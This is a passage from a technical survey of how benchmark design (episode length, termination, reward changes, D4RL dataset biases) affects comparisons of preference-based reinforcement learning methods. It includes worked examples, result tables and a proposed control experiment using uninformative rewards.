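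In an even smaller problem by Pardo and colleagues, the agent can wait for no reward or jump, which gains 1 point immediately and loses 1 point at every later step. The best plan is to jump on the very last step. An agent that doesn't observe the remaining time can't do this, so its best option is never to jump. This matters for preference learning because a fixed-horizon environment ends every episode at the time limit. On Hopper with a limit of 300 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, agents that observed the remaining time and agents that didn't did equally well early in training. The agents that didn't observe it fell behind later, when they stayed up long enough to reach the limit more often.

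### Four methods as the horizon grows

Assmus and colleagues trained four preference methods at a range of horizons. Their own method, SP3O, learns from comparisons of short segments, while P3O, Online DPO and ZPG learn from comparisons of whole episodes. None of the four fits a reward model. At each horizon, they trained 100 randomly initialised policies per method, updated each policy 100 times and averaged the final reward per step. The table shows how this average changed as the horizon grew.

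| Method | What the judges compare | Ant | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SP3O | Segments | Rose | Flat | Rose |
| P3O | Episodes | Flat | Flat | Fell |
| Online DPO | Episodes | Rose | Fell | Fell |
| ZPG | Episodes | Fell | Fell | Fell |

The gaps between methods therefore depend on the horizon, and the effect differs between robots. On Swimmer, SP3O improved with longer episodes while the other three methods got worse. Longer episodes helped Online DPO on Ant but hurt it on HalfCheetah.

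Assmus and colleagues present the scores as curves, without a table of values. They report that SP3O came first on all three tasks at the longest horizon with at least one of its three segment lengths (5, 20 or 50 steps). SP3O therefore had three chances to win, compared with one for each rival. They also describe SP3O as better in most settings, which suggests that a different method sometimes led at shorter horizons.

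Part of the trend may come from how the researchers measured feedback. They gave each method the same number of steps to compare, not the same number of comparisons. At each update, P3O and Online DPO compare 45 pairs of episodes, while SP3O compares pairs of 20-step segments. With a horizon of 1,000, the 45 pairs contain 90,000 steps, so SP3O gets 2,250 comparisons. With a horizon of 100, it gets 225. This is fair if a person's effort depends on how much behaviour they watch. If it depends on how many comparisons they make, SP3O gets 50 times as much feedback as the other two methods at a horizon of 1,000.

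SP3O's simulated judges also use more information than a person who sees only a short clip has, because they add the discounted reward the robot collected after each segment to that segment's own reward. Assmus and colleagues argue that people extrapolate in this way, for example by preferring a clip in which the robot is getting closer to its goal. B-Pref's simulated teachers don't count later reward, so changing the horizon might affect SP3O differently under B-Pref's rules.

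Assmus and colleagues did prevent a different distortion, in which longer episodes make the judges more reliable. Suppose one policy earns 0.1 points more per step than another. The gap in return is 10 points at a horizon of 100 and 100 points at a horizon of 1,000. If judges multiplied the gap by 0.01 at both horizons before using the Bradley-Terry formula, they would pick the better episode about 52% of the time at the first horizon and 73% at the second. Assmus and colleagues instead multiply the gap by 10 divided by the horizon, which gives 73% in both cases. Anyone who changes the horizon without adjusting such a formula also changes how reliable the judges are, at least when they compare whole episodes.

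The same researchers also trained a language model to produce less toxic text. They varied the length of its training outputs from 64 to 256 tokens (pieces of words) but tested every version on outputs of 64 tokens. Longer training outputs made SP3O learn faster and slowed P3O and Online DPO. Because the test stayed the same, a change in how performance was measured can't explain this result. However, each setting had only five runs, and SP3O again received more comparisons as the outputs got longer.

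### Hopper in three versions

*Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) tests whether results carry over from one version of Hopper to another. It uses the standard Gym version, the Gym version with termination switched off, and the Control Suite version. The Control Suite's robot has an extra joint, and its task has the suite's usual bounded reward and fixed episode length. If the robot falls, it receives no further reward in that episode unless it gets up.

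This study tested ordinary reinforcement learning, with agents that received the true reward. Its results still matter for preference methods because most of them train the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. PEBBLE, for example, uses SAC, one of the three algorithms in the study. The other two, MBPO and ALM, also learn a model that predicts what will happen next. Voelcker and colleagues averaged 30 runs of each algorithm.

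| Version of Hopper | SAC | ALM | MBPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gym | Solved the task | As good as SAC or better | As good as SAC or better |
| Gym without termination | Similar to the standard version | Similar to the standard version | Struggled |
| Control Suite | Struggled | Earned no reward | Earned no reward |

Neither the scores nor the ranking carried over from Gym to the Control Suite. Switching off termination hurt MBPO, even though the robot's body and its reward for hopping stayed the same. It made little difference to SAC or ALM, so termination can't explain most of the gap between the Gym and Control Suite results. The gap might be due to the different body, the different reward or the algorithms' settings. Voelcker and colleagues kept the same settings for every version, and MBPO and ALM still failed on the Control Suite after moderate tuning. TD-MPC2, which also learns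 a predictive model, does well there, so not all algorithms of this kind fail.

Voelcker and colleagues also tested DIAYN, which receives no reward and tries to learn skills that are easy to tell apart. In the original DIAYN paper, it learned a variety of dynamic movements on a Hopper with early termination. On the Control Suite's Hopper, almost all the skills consisted of moving into a pose within the first 50 to 100 steps and staying there. Static poses are easy to tell apart, and the episode doesn't end there when the robot lies down. The researchers conclude that DIAYN depends on early termination to work as intended. This is plausible, but the two Hoppers also have different bodies, and the researchers don't report a DIAYN run on the Gym version with termination switched off.

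The SAC results suggest that removing Hopper's termination does not make the task much harder for SAC, which many preference methods use. If a SAC-based preference method does much worse without termination, the learned reward is a likely cause.

### When termination changes the size of an effect

In *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) switched Hopper's termination on and off in a different kind of experiment, where a "preference" is a set of weights on several objectives, such as 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for saving energy. The agent receives these weights as an input and should adapt its behaviour to them, so nobody compares clips and the agent doesn't have to infer what anyone wants.

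Bonin and colleagues tested a technique for reusing old data. After an episode, it replaces the weights the agent was given with weights that match the trade-off the agent achieved, and trains on the data as if those had been the request. This makes little sense when the robot falls almost immediately, because a short stumble reflects hardly any trade-off between speed and energy. The technique still treats it as an example of what the user wanted.

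The researchers measured the harm as an effect size, which is the technique's average score minus the unmodified method's, divided by the typical spread between runs. In the default Hopper, which has termination on, the effect was −2.86 (95% confidence interval −5.46 to −1.12). With termination off, it shrank to −0.51 (−0.78 to 0.11). A researcher who used only the default would conclude that the technique is harmful, even though the interval without termination includes zero and so doesn't rule out that the technique makes no difference there.

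An effect size can also shrink because the runs become more variable, even if the loss in points is unchanged. Bonin and colleagues therefore also compared the losses in points. The loss was about 105 points larger with termination on (interval roughly 66 to 140), which is a large difference given that the unmodified method scores about 178 in that setting.

Short episodes probably explain much of it. In a related test, the researchers stopped the technique from changing the weights in episodes of fewer than 200 steps, which recovered 61% of the loss. Termination isn't the only cause, because some of the largest losses occurred on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, whose episodes never end early. The effect of termination depended on how the technique calculated the new weights. With an earlier formula, which ignores objectives that are always negative, the researchers couldn't detect a difference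 between the two versions of Hopper.

This experiment shows that termination can greatly change the measured gap between two methods on the same robot, even when both receive the true reward for every objective. Termination is usually removed because it can leak information about a hidden reward, but this result shows that it can also distort a comparison when no reward is hidden. The experiment can't show how termination affects learning from human judgements.

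### Four tasks, three of them changed

Brown and colleagues changed rewards as well as episode lengths when they tested LEOPARD, a method that learns a reward model from comparisons and demonstrations together. They wanted every episode to have a fixed length, to avoid complications in learning from either kind of feedback. HalfCheetah already had fixed-length episodes, so they modified only the other three tasks.

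| Task | Horizon | Segment length | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 32 | None |
| Ant | 1,000 | 32 | An unhealthy state no longer ends the episode |
| Lunar Lander | 250 | 32 | −1 per step after a crash, +1 per step after a landing |
| Cliff Walking | 250 | 16 | +5 per step at the goal |

Removing termination from Ant makes low scores lower. A robot that wastes effort can lose points at every step, and without termination it keeps losing them after it falls or flips over. One rival method, AILP, averaged −1,130 in one of its settings, or about −1.1 points per step. If a fall had ended each episode at step 100 and the robot had lost points at the same rate until then, the score would have been about −113. The behaviour would be equally bad, but the gap in scores between a failing method and a successful one is much larger on the modified task.

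On Lunar Lander, the timing of the landing becomes important. The standard version gives 100 points for coming to rest and deducts 100 for a crash, regardless of when either happens. Brown and colleagues appear to have replaced these with per-step rewards. With that change, a craft that lands at step 100 collects 150 points by the end of the episode, while one that lands at step 240 collects only 10.

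This can reverse the order of two policies. Suppose the early lander earns 100 points for its approach and the late one earns 150. Their totals are 200 and 250 under the standard reward, but 250 and 160 under the modified one. A policy that will crash also gains a point for each step it delays the crash. The usual threshold of 200 points for solving Lunar Lander is based on the standard reward, so it no longer has its original meaning.

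The next table gives LEOPARD's average final scores with five combinations of feedback. A good demonstration comes from an agent trained on the true reward, and a bad one comes from an agent trained on the negative of that reward. Brown and colleagues ran 16 random seeds for each setting and left some extreme runs out of the Cliff Walking averages.

| Feedback | HalfCheetah | Ant | Lunar Lander | Cliff Walking |
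| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 4,960 | 1,510 | −163 | −252 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 3,000 | −34 | 580 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 2,630 | −140 | 670 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 754 | −169 | 883 |
| All three | 3,640 | 1,580 | −120 | 514 |

With comparisons and good demonstrations, LEOPARD outscored both competing methods on every task. Their best scores were 1,540 on HalfCheetah, 150 on Ant, −684 on Lunar Lander and 1 on Cliff Walking. Task changes can't explain the lead on HalfCheetah, because Brown and colleagues didn't modify that task. With good demonstrations only, a competing method called DeepIRL scored 849 on Cliff Walking against LEOPARD's 580, but the runs varied too much for this to be a clear win.

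No combination of feedback was best in every environment. On Cliff Walking, good and bad demonstrations without comparisons have the highest score in Brown and colleagues' table and the full mixture has the second-lowest, although they write that the full mixture did best.

### Cliff Walking, worked out

In the original Cliff Walking, an ordinary move costs 1 point and a fall costs 100. If an agent reaches the goal at step n after f falls, it has made n − f ordinary moves, so

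original return = −(n − f) − 100f = −n − 99f.

In Brown and colleagues' version, the agent then stays at the goal for the remaining 250 − n steps and earns 5 points for each. If the move onto the goal still costs 1 point,

modified return = −n − 99f + 5 × (250 − n) = 1,250 − 6n − 99f.

The table applies both formulas to four policies.

| Policy | Original return | Modified return |
| --- | --- | --- |
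| Arrives at step 13 without falling | −13 | 1,172 |
| Arrives at step 30 after one fall | −129 | 971 |
| Arrives at step 60 without falling | −60 | 890 |
| Wanders for 250 steps without falling or arriving | −250 | −250 |

The best and worst of these four policies are the same under both rewards, but the middle two change places. If one method reliably produced the agent that falls once and another reliably produced the slow, careful agent, the second method would rank above the first in a paper that used the original reward and below it in a paper that used the modified reward.

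The order changes because the modification increases the penalty for delay but not the penalty for a fall. Each extra step before arrival lowers the score by 1 point under the original reward and by 6 under the modified one, where the agent loses 1 point for the move and misses 5 points at the goal. A fall therefore lowers the score as much as 99 steps of delay in the original task, but only as much as 16.5 steps in the modified task. Whether a person would accept a fall to save 30 steps depends on what the task is supposed to represent. Brown and colleagues chose +5 for an unrelated reason, which was that PPO, a standard algorithm, learned well with it when it had direct access to the reward.

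They could have fixed the episode length without changing the order of the policies. If the agent earned 0 per step at the goal, the return would be −n − 99f, as before. A zero reward would match the usual convention for termination, which treats the goal as an absorbing state with no reward. They could also have kept the +5 and changed the reward for a fall from −100 to −595. The modified return would then be 1,250 plus 6 times the original return, which preserves the order of all policies that arrive within 250 steps. PPO might have learned less well with either reward.

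### A separate reward for the labels

In the Cliff Walking experiment, under both the original and the modified reward, a teacher who adds up rewards can't tell which of two agents is walking towards the goal until one of them arrives. Brown and colleagues' simulated teacher therefore labels comparisons using another reward, which varies between −1 and 5 depending on how close the agent is to the start and to the goal. The penalty for a fall is still 100. The researchers intended this reward to imitate a person's sense of which behaviour is nearly right.

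They don't give an exact formula. If the reward rises in proportion to the agent's relative distance from the start, it is

−1 + 6 × distance from start / (distance from start + distance from goal).

In the cell directly above the goal, the distances are 12 and 1, and the teacher's reward is about 4.5, compared with 5 at the goal. An agent can stay in this cell by pushing against the edge of the board. A small error in the learned reward could therefore make staying there look better than reaching the goal, even though the reward used for scoring gives −1 per step there and 5 at the goal.

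LEOPARD's result with comparisons alone is consistent with this. Its average score was −252, almost exactly the −250 an agent would get by wandering for the whole episode without falling or reaching the goal. The agents had apparently learned to avoid the cliff but not to enter the goal. But Brown and colleagues don't report where the agents spent their time, and agents that never explored far enough to find the goal would get the same score.

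The separate reward also makes it harder to compare types of feedback. The demonstrations and their rankings come from the reward used for scoring, while the comparisons come from the shaped reward. The gap between −252 with comparisons and 580 with good demonstrations might therefore reflect the difference between the two rewards, as well as how much an agent can learn from each kind of feedback.

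### Which changes to a reward are harmless

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies, because it multiplies each return by that number too, whether or not episodes can end early. A perfectly reliable simulated teacher also gives the same answers, but a noisy one such as B-Pref's Stoc does not.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step is guaranteed to be harmless only if all episodes have the same length, as the earlier example of the upright and falling robots showed.

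The third harmless change is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. The researcher gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. The agent earns extra reward for moving to a state with a higher potential and loses it again when it moves back. Over an episode that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T after T steps, the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted return changes by

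γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The policy has no influence on the starting state, so the second term makes no difference to the order of policies. The first term disappears if three conditions hold:

- The potential depends only on the state, and not on the action or the route the agent took.
- The shaping uses the same discount factor as the return that the researcher wants to preserve.
- The potential is zero wherever an episode can end. With a fixed horizon, this includes every state the agent might be in when time runs out, so the potential may have to depend on the remaining time as well.

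The second condition is easy to break, because many papers train agents on a discounted return but report the undiscounted sum of rewards. Shaping with γ = 0.99 doesn't change which policy has the best discounted return, but it can change how policies rank by undiscounted sum. Researchers can avoid this by using the shaped reward only for training and scoring agents with the original reward.

Cliff Walking without discounting is a simple example. If the potential of each cell is minus the number of moves in the shortest safe route to the goal, it is −13 at the start and 0 at the goal. A move towards the goal then earns −1 + 1 = 0, and a move away earns −1 − 1 = −2. Every policy that reaches the goal gains 13 points. In the original task, the score of the agent that falls once rises from −129 to −116, and that of the slow, careful agent rises from −60 to −47, so their order doesn't change.

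The third condition matters when time runs out before the agent reaches the goal. An agent that wanders for 250 steps and ends next to the goal would get −238, while one that ends at the start would get −250, although both had the same return before shaping. Setting the potential to zero at the last step removes this difference.

This kind of shaping preserves the order of policies, but it can change a simulated teacher's labels. Over a segment, it adds the potential of the last state minus that of the first, and this difference can vary between segments. In Cliff Walking, two moves towards the goal and two moves away each earn −2 before shaping. After shaping, they earn 0 and −4. These are the negatives of the segments' regrets under Knox and colleagues' account, 0 and 4, because the potential equals the value of each cell under the best policy. A teacher who adds up this shaped reward therefore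 gives the same answers as one who judges by regret.

Brown and colleagues' reward for labels credits the agent at every step for being near the goal, so the agent can raise its total by staying there. This reward is not potential-based, because a potential-based reward credits the agent only for getting closer, and waiting would not raise its total.

The table lists the common changes, assuming the researcher uses the changed reward for both labels and scores. The last column applies to a perfectly reliable teacher who compares segments of equal length.

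| Change | Can it reverse the order of policies? | Can it change the labels? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplying all rewards by a positive number | No | No |
| Adding a constant at every step, fixed horizon | No | No |
| Adding a constant at every step, episodes can end early | Yes | No |
| Potential-based shaping, all conditions met | No | Yes |
| Adding a reward for waiting at the goal | Yes | Yes |
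| Removing or rescaling one part of the reward | Yes | Yes |
| Capping the reward at each step | Yes | Yes |

Capping the reward at each step can reverse the ranking of two policies, even though it never makes a better step score lower than a worse one. Suppose one policy earns 10 points and then 0, and another earns 4 points twice. The first has the higher return, 10 against 8. With a cap of 5 points per step, the returns are 5 and 8, so the second policy ranks higher.

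Whether the ranking reverses in practice depends on which policies are compared. For example, removing the effort penalty can reverse the order of two Hopper policies only if their scores were almost tied. Ant's penalty is much larger, so removing it can reverse the order even when the gap is wide.

A change that keeps policies in the same order can still affect which method ranks first, because it can alter how easily each method finds a good policy. Potential-based shaping can make a good policy easier to find, which may help a method that explores too little more than one that already explores well. Multiplying all rewards by 10 makes a noisy teacher's labels more reliable, which can help a method that handles inconsistent labels poorly.

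## Whether the tasks can tell good reward learning from bad

Scores can rank preference methods only if a better learned reward leads to a better score. On some popular tasks it doesn't. Researchers have replaced the rewards with zeros or random numbers and still trained agents about as good as those trained with the true reward. The clearest cases come from offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour.

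Each entry in an offline dataset records the state, action, reward and next state for one step. In preference learning, the teacher compares recorded segments, and the reward model's outputs replace the recorded rewards before an offline algorithm trains the policy. The data usually comes from D4RL, a collection Justin Fu and colleagues released in 2020. For each robot, it has a "random" dataset from an untrained policy, a "medium" one from a partly trained policy and an "expert" one from a fully trained policy. "Medium-expert" mixes the last two in equal parts, and "medium-replay" holds the behaviour stored while a partly trained policy was learning. On D4RL's normalised scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

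### Training without the reward

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested 17 D4RL datasets by training agents with the true reward, with zero at every step, and with a constant equal to the dataset's average reward. The table gives some of the agents' returns, averaged over three runs of the advantage-weighted regression (AWR) algorithm.

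| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze2D-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Hopper-medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 |

In the maze task, where a ball rolls to a target, the agent needs the true reward to perform well. It hardly needs it on HalfCheetah-medium, and on four of the five Hopper datasets, agents trained with a constant reward did better than agents trained with the true one.

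AWR's formula explains why. The algorithm copies recorded actions but gives each one the weight

exp((R − V(s)) / β),

where R is the return that followed the action in the recording, V(s) is the average return from that state and β controls how much the difference matters. With zero reward, every weight is 1, so AWR simply imitates the data. With a constant reward of 1, and without discounting, R is the number of steps left in the recording. Suppose two recordings pass through the same state, and the robot falls 100 steps later in one and 300 steps later in the other. V(s) is then 200. If β is 100, the weights are exp(−1) = 0.37 and exp(1) = 2.72, so the agent copies the longer-lasting hop about seven times as strongly. The lengths of the episodes tell it which actions prevent a fall.

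The scores fit this explanation. The constant reward scored higher than the zero reward on all five Hopper datasets. On HalfCheetah, where every episode has the same length, the two rewards should perform alike, and their scores were within 4% of each other on four of five datasets.

To choose datasets for their own experiments, Shin and colleagues calculated

degradation = (true − best uninformative) / (true − worst uninformative),

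with negative values set to 0. The uninformative scores are those of the constant reward, the zero reward and the random policy. Maze2D-medium gets (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5) = 86%, and Hopper-medium gets 0%. With a cut-off of 20%, they kept five of the 17 datasets: two mazes, a traffic simulation, HalfCheetah-random and one of three kitchen tasks for a robot arm.

Some of these choices were close. HalfCheetah-random has a degradation of 20.0% in the 2023 version of the paper. An earlier version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), kept the same five tasks with a cut-off of 25%, which HalfCheetah-random would miss with its 2023 figure. The kitchen task's published score is 0.3 with either the true reward or zero reward, so its 25% degradation depends on digits lost in rounding.

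Shin and colleagues also built tasks whose goal can't be inferred from the recordings. In one maze, the teacher wants the ball to avoid a region on the way to the target. In another, the ball should circle the maze anticlockwise, although the dataset contains only trips between random points and no complete circuit. They also recorded 1,000 random CartPole episodes of 200 steps each, with the pole free to swing below the track. From the same recordings, an agent can learn to balance the pole or to spin it in either direction, depending on the comparisons. The agent trained to balance the pole did so for 111 steps per episode, compared with 23 in the data, and the agent trained to spin it anticlockwise did so for 190, compared with 72. Imitating one dataset can't produce such different behaviours, so these tasks do test the learned reward.

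### The survival instinct

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that several offline algorithms could even succeed with the true reward negated. Their explanation has four steps:

1. A dataset covers only part of what a robot could do. The algorithm has to guess the value of anything else, and an overestimate would attract the agent to behaviour that nobody has tested.
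2. Offline algorithms therefore use pessimism. They lower the estimated value of actions that lead away from recorded states, or keep the policy close to recorded actions.
3. If the reward is zero everywhere, pessimism alone decides which policy looks best. The agent learns to stay among recorded states for as long as possible, which Li and colleagues call the survival instinct.
4. In Hopper, recording stops soon after the robot becomes unhealthy. Staying among recorded states means staying upright, and the recorded robots that stayed upright were mostly hopping forward.

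Pessimism about unfamiliar states can outweigh even a harmful reward. Suppose a hopping robot receives −1 for every step it stays upright. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying upright forever is worth −100. In ordinary training, the robot would learn to fall. But the implementation of ATAC, one of the algorithms that Li and colleagues tested, can assign an unfamiliar state a value as low as −200 in this case. If falling leads to unfamiliar states, the robot may prefer to keep hopping.

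This depends on how the dataset represents a fall. D4RL marks the final step as terminal, and algorithms treat whatever follows as worth 0. A fall then counts as familiar behaviour, and under the negated reward, the 0 that follows it looks better than −100. Li and colleagues therefore deleted the terminal steps from Hopper and Walker2d whenever they used a wrong reward. To separate the effect of deleting these steps from the effect of the wrong reward, they also trained with the true reward on data without terminal steps.

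Each normalised score in the table comes from ten runs. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes IQL as the algorithm that previous offline preference work used. The random reward is a number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each step.

| Dataset and algorithm | True reward | True reward, terminal steps deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
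| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper-medium, ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper-medium, IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Hopper-medium-replay, ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper-medium-replay, IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert, ATAC | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert, IQL | 94.8 | – | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 |

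On Hopper-medium, ATAC did better with any of the wrong rewards than with the true one. A preference method could learn a useless reward there and still get an excellent score.

Hopper-medium-replay contains more varied behaviour, so a policy has more ways to stay within the data, and ATAC's scores fell with wrong rewards. IQL's scores fell much further, but deleting the terminal steps had already reduced its score with the true reward to 6.1. So its low scores with wrong rewards don't show that it needs a good reward on the original D4RL dataset.

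HalfCheetah-medium-expert has no falls and contains both good and mediocre running, so the agent needs the reward to determine which to copy. Wrong rewards lowered both algorithms' scores by at least 24 points. Shin and colleagues had rejected this dataset because performance degraded by only 11%, but their AWR agent earned just 670 with the true reward, compared with 4,096 on HalfCheetah-medium. Since the medium-expert data includes better running, the low percentage probably reflects a failure of AWR. Whether a dataset can test reward learning therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the data.

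Li and colleagues probably overstate how well a wrong reward would do in practice. For every dataset and reward, they tried up to four settings of these algorithms and kept the one that scored best under the true reward. Even an agent trained on zeros therefore benefited from the true reward, because they used it to choose the agent's settings. They did use new random seeds for the final runs, which removes the advantage of picking a lucky run but not of picking good settings.

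The survival instinct can also help an agent finish a task. For 15 Meta-World tasks, Li and colleagues marked success as terminal, which makes the goal a state where the agent can stay forever without leaving the data. Failed recordings stopped after 500 steps. On the peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded in 82% of episodes with the true reward, 88% with a zero reward and 92% with the negated reward, compared with 58% for imitating the data. Standard Meta-World episodes all last 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeds, and Li and colleagues say that data recorded that way generally lacks this bias.

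### Datasets on which the learned reward matters

Choi and colleagues cited these problems when they replaced D4RL with new data from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite. Their main datasets come from the stored experience of agents in training, so they contain both failed and successful attempts. The table gives IQL's success rates (%) with the true reward, an ordinary reward model and their own method, LiRE.

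| Task | True reward | Ordinary, 500 labels | Ordinary, 1,000 labels | LiRE, 500 labels | LiRE, 1,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Button-press-topdown | 88 | 10 | 9 | 67 | 83 |
| Box-close | 93 | 10 | 17 | 52 | 89 |
| Sweep | 98 | 80 | 91 | 78 | 76 |
| Drawer-open | 100 | 98 | 96 | 99 | 100 |

On Button-press-topdown and Box-close, an agent trained with a poor reward model fails about nine times in ten, even though the same algorithm succeeds with the true reward. Success on these datasets therefore depends on the quality of the reward. Drawer-open is less useful for comparing reward models because the agent already scores close to the maximum with the ordinary one. The scores alone don't show whether a good reward is easy to learn for that task or the agent needs little help from the reward.

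LiRE differs from an ordinary reward model in how it collects comparisons. It adds each new segment to a ranked list by binary search, comparing it first with a segment near the middle, then with one in the upper or lower half, and so on. By default it starts a new list after 100 answers. Those answers rank about 47 segments, which can yield roughly 1,100 training pairs.

LiRE also replaces the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry formula with the summed rewards themselves:

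P(teacher prefers A) = R(A) / (R(A) + R(B)).

On Box-close with 500 labels, the success rate was 10% with neither change, 23% with the list alone, 11% with the new formula alone and 52% with both. The formula needs positive sums, so LiRE makes every reward positive. The side effect wouldn't show in these tasks, but in standard Hopper, positive rewards alone would encourage the robot to stay upright, whatever the labels were.

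### What offline papers use now

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 show that D4RL is still in use, though they are too few to represent the field. Only *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) avoids D4RL's locomotion data specifically because of the survival instinct. It mainly uses Control Suite data from ExORL, which was collected by agents exploring without a reward. With such varied data, results should depend more on the learned reward. The paper also uses human-labelled data for a robot hand manipulating a pen, and the Button-press-topdown dataset from Choi and colleagues.

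*PrefMoE* (2026) uses the D4RL medium-expert and medium-replay datasets for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, two mazes for the Ant robot, and five Meta-World tasks. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* also combines medium-expert and medium-replay datasets from D4RL with Meta-World. Neither paper uses Hopper-medium, where the wrong rewards did so well. But wrong rewards can also do well on Hopper-medium-expert, where ATAC scored 104.2 with the true reward and 106.4 with a reward of zero.

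*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses D4RL locomotion data with human labels that Changyeon Kim and colleagues released with *Preference Transformer* in 2023. Domain experts compared pairs of 100-step segments using written criteria. They labelled 500 pairs for the medium-replay datasets of Hopper and Walker2d and 100 pairs for each of the other datasets. *PrefMoE* uses crowdsourced labels for its locomotion tasks.

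Human labels make the comparisons more realistic, but they don't remove the bias in the recordings. If an agent can score well after training on a dataset with every reward set to zero, a good score with human labels on that dataset isn't evidence that it learned what the labellers wanted.

### Can an easy task still compare label efficiency?

A researcher might still use a task on which a constant reward does well to compare how many labels different methods need. A method that reaches a given score with 50 labeled comparisons seems more efficient than one that needs 500.

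A task can separate good reward learning from bad only if the agent's score without any labels is clearly below its score with the true reward. Shin and colleagues' results can be used to check this. They tested five ways of choosing which segments to compare, including random choice, and rescaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an agent trained on the true reward gets 100. The table gives the scores for their uninformative rewards on the same scale.

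| Dataset | Zero reward | Constant reward | The five ways of choosing comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze2D-umaze | 10 | 13 | 61 to 94 |
| Maze2D-medium | −11 | −16 | 44 to 86 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 95 | 97 | 94 to 103 |
| Hopper-medium | 83 | 104 | 89 to 94 |

In the mazes, labels improve the score a great deal, and some ways of choosing which pairs to label help more than others. On Maze2D-medium, choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed gave a score of 86, compared with 72 for choosing pairs at random. This comparison is meaningful, although three runs per method are too few to confirm a small difference.

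On Hopper-medium, all five methods did worse than a constant reward that needed no labels. The best of the five may have scored highest because its reward model interfered least with what the agent would have learned anyway, so its score doesn't show that it was the most label-efficient.

The reply therefore holds for tasks such as Box-close, where doubling the labels raised LiRE's success rate from 52% to 89%, but not for Hopper-medium with AWR. Researchers can't tell whether it holds in a given case unless they also measure the score without labels.

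### The control experiment

Li and colleagues recommend training offline algorithms on wrong rewards as well as the true one. For a preference paper, this would mean adding results for a constant reward and a random reward, with the dataset and algorithm unchanged. Four details affect whether the comparison is fair:

- **The sign of the constant.** Where episodes can end early, the control should include a positive and a negative constant, because they can push the agent in opposite directions. A random reward between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, so it tends to favour long episodes just as a positive constant does.
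- **Terminal steps.** They should be present in all the runs or absent from all of them. Otherwise the difference in score may come from deleting them, as IQL's results on Hopper-medium-replay illustrate.
- **Settings.** The uninformative rewards should use the same settings as the learned reward, or get the same amount of tuning.
- **Methods without a reward model.** Some methods train the policy directly from comparisons, so there is no reward to replace. Researchers can train these on labels chosen by coin toss.

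The results also give a more useful way to report a score:

share of the gap closed = (learned − uninformative) / (true − uninformative).

Each term is the score an agent reaches with that kind of reward, and "uninformative" is the best score among the controls. On Maze2D-medium, Shin and colleagues' best method closed (86.4 + 11.5) / (100 + 11.5), or about 88%, of the gap. On Hopper-medium, the constant reward outscored the true one, so there is no gap to close, and with that algorithm the dataset can't rank reward learners.

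The control takes a manageable amount of compute. A typical training run by Li and colleagues took about 5.5 hours on a cloud machine. Testing three uninformative rewards on six datasets, with five runs per combination, would take 90 runs, or about 500 machine-hours. The results don't depend on the preference method, so one group could publish them for common combinations of data, algorithm and settings, and later papers that used the same combinations could reuse them.

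## Which results from different papers can be compared

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed asking the teacher only questions that help choose between policies that might be the best. For their robot tests, they followed the experiments of Christiano and colleagues as closely as they could. The match wasn't exact, partly because Christiano and colleagues had not released their code and had left some settings out of their paper. An appendix lists the differences.

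| Part of the experiment | Christiano and colleagues | Lindner and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | Several neural networks | One network with a Bayesian last layer |
| Learning algorithm | TRPO | SAC |
| When the teacher answers | 25% of comparisons at the start, then at a rate roughly proportional to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000) | 25% at the start, then at a rate proportional to 1/T |
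| Clip length | 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task | 40 steps on every task |
| Robot's position | Unclear whether the reward model sees it | Hidden from the reward model |
| Replacement for termination | A penalty of unknown size | An alive bonus |

Lindner and colleagues chose a different reward model because it suits their method, and SAC because it needs less experience than TRPO. The other differences come mainly from missing information. Their schedule for requesting comparisons differs considerably from the original. Over 10 million training steps, the original formula puts about 70% of the comparisons that remain after the start into the first half of training. Theirs puts about 91% there, so the reward model gets few comparisons of the better behaviour that appears later.

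The reward depends on how the robot's position changes, so it is much easier to learn when the reward model's input includes that position. Lindner and colleagues left the position out of the input. If Christiano and colleagues included it, any gap between the two papers' scores partly reflects this difference.

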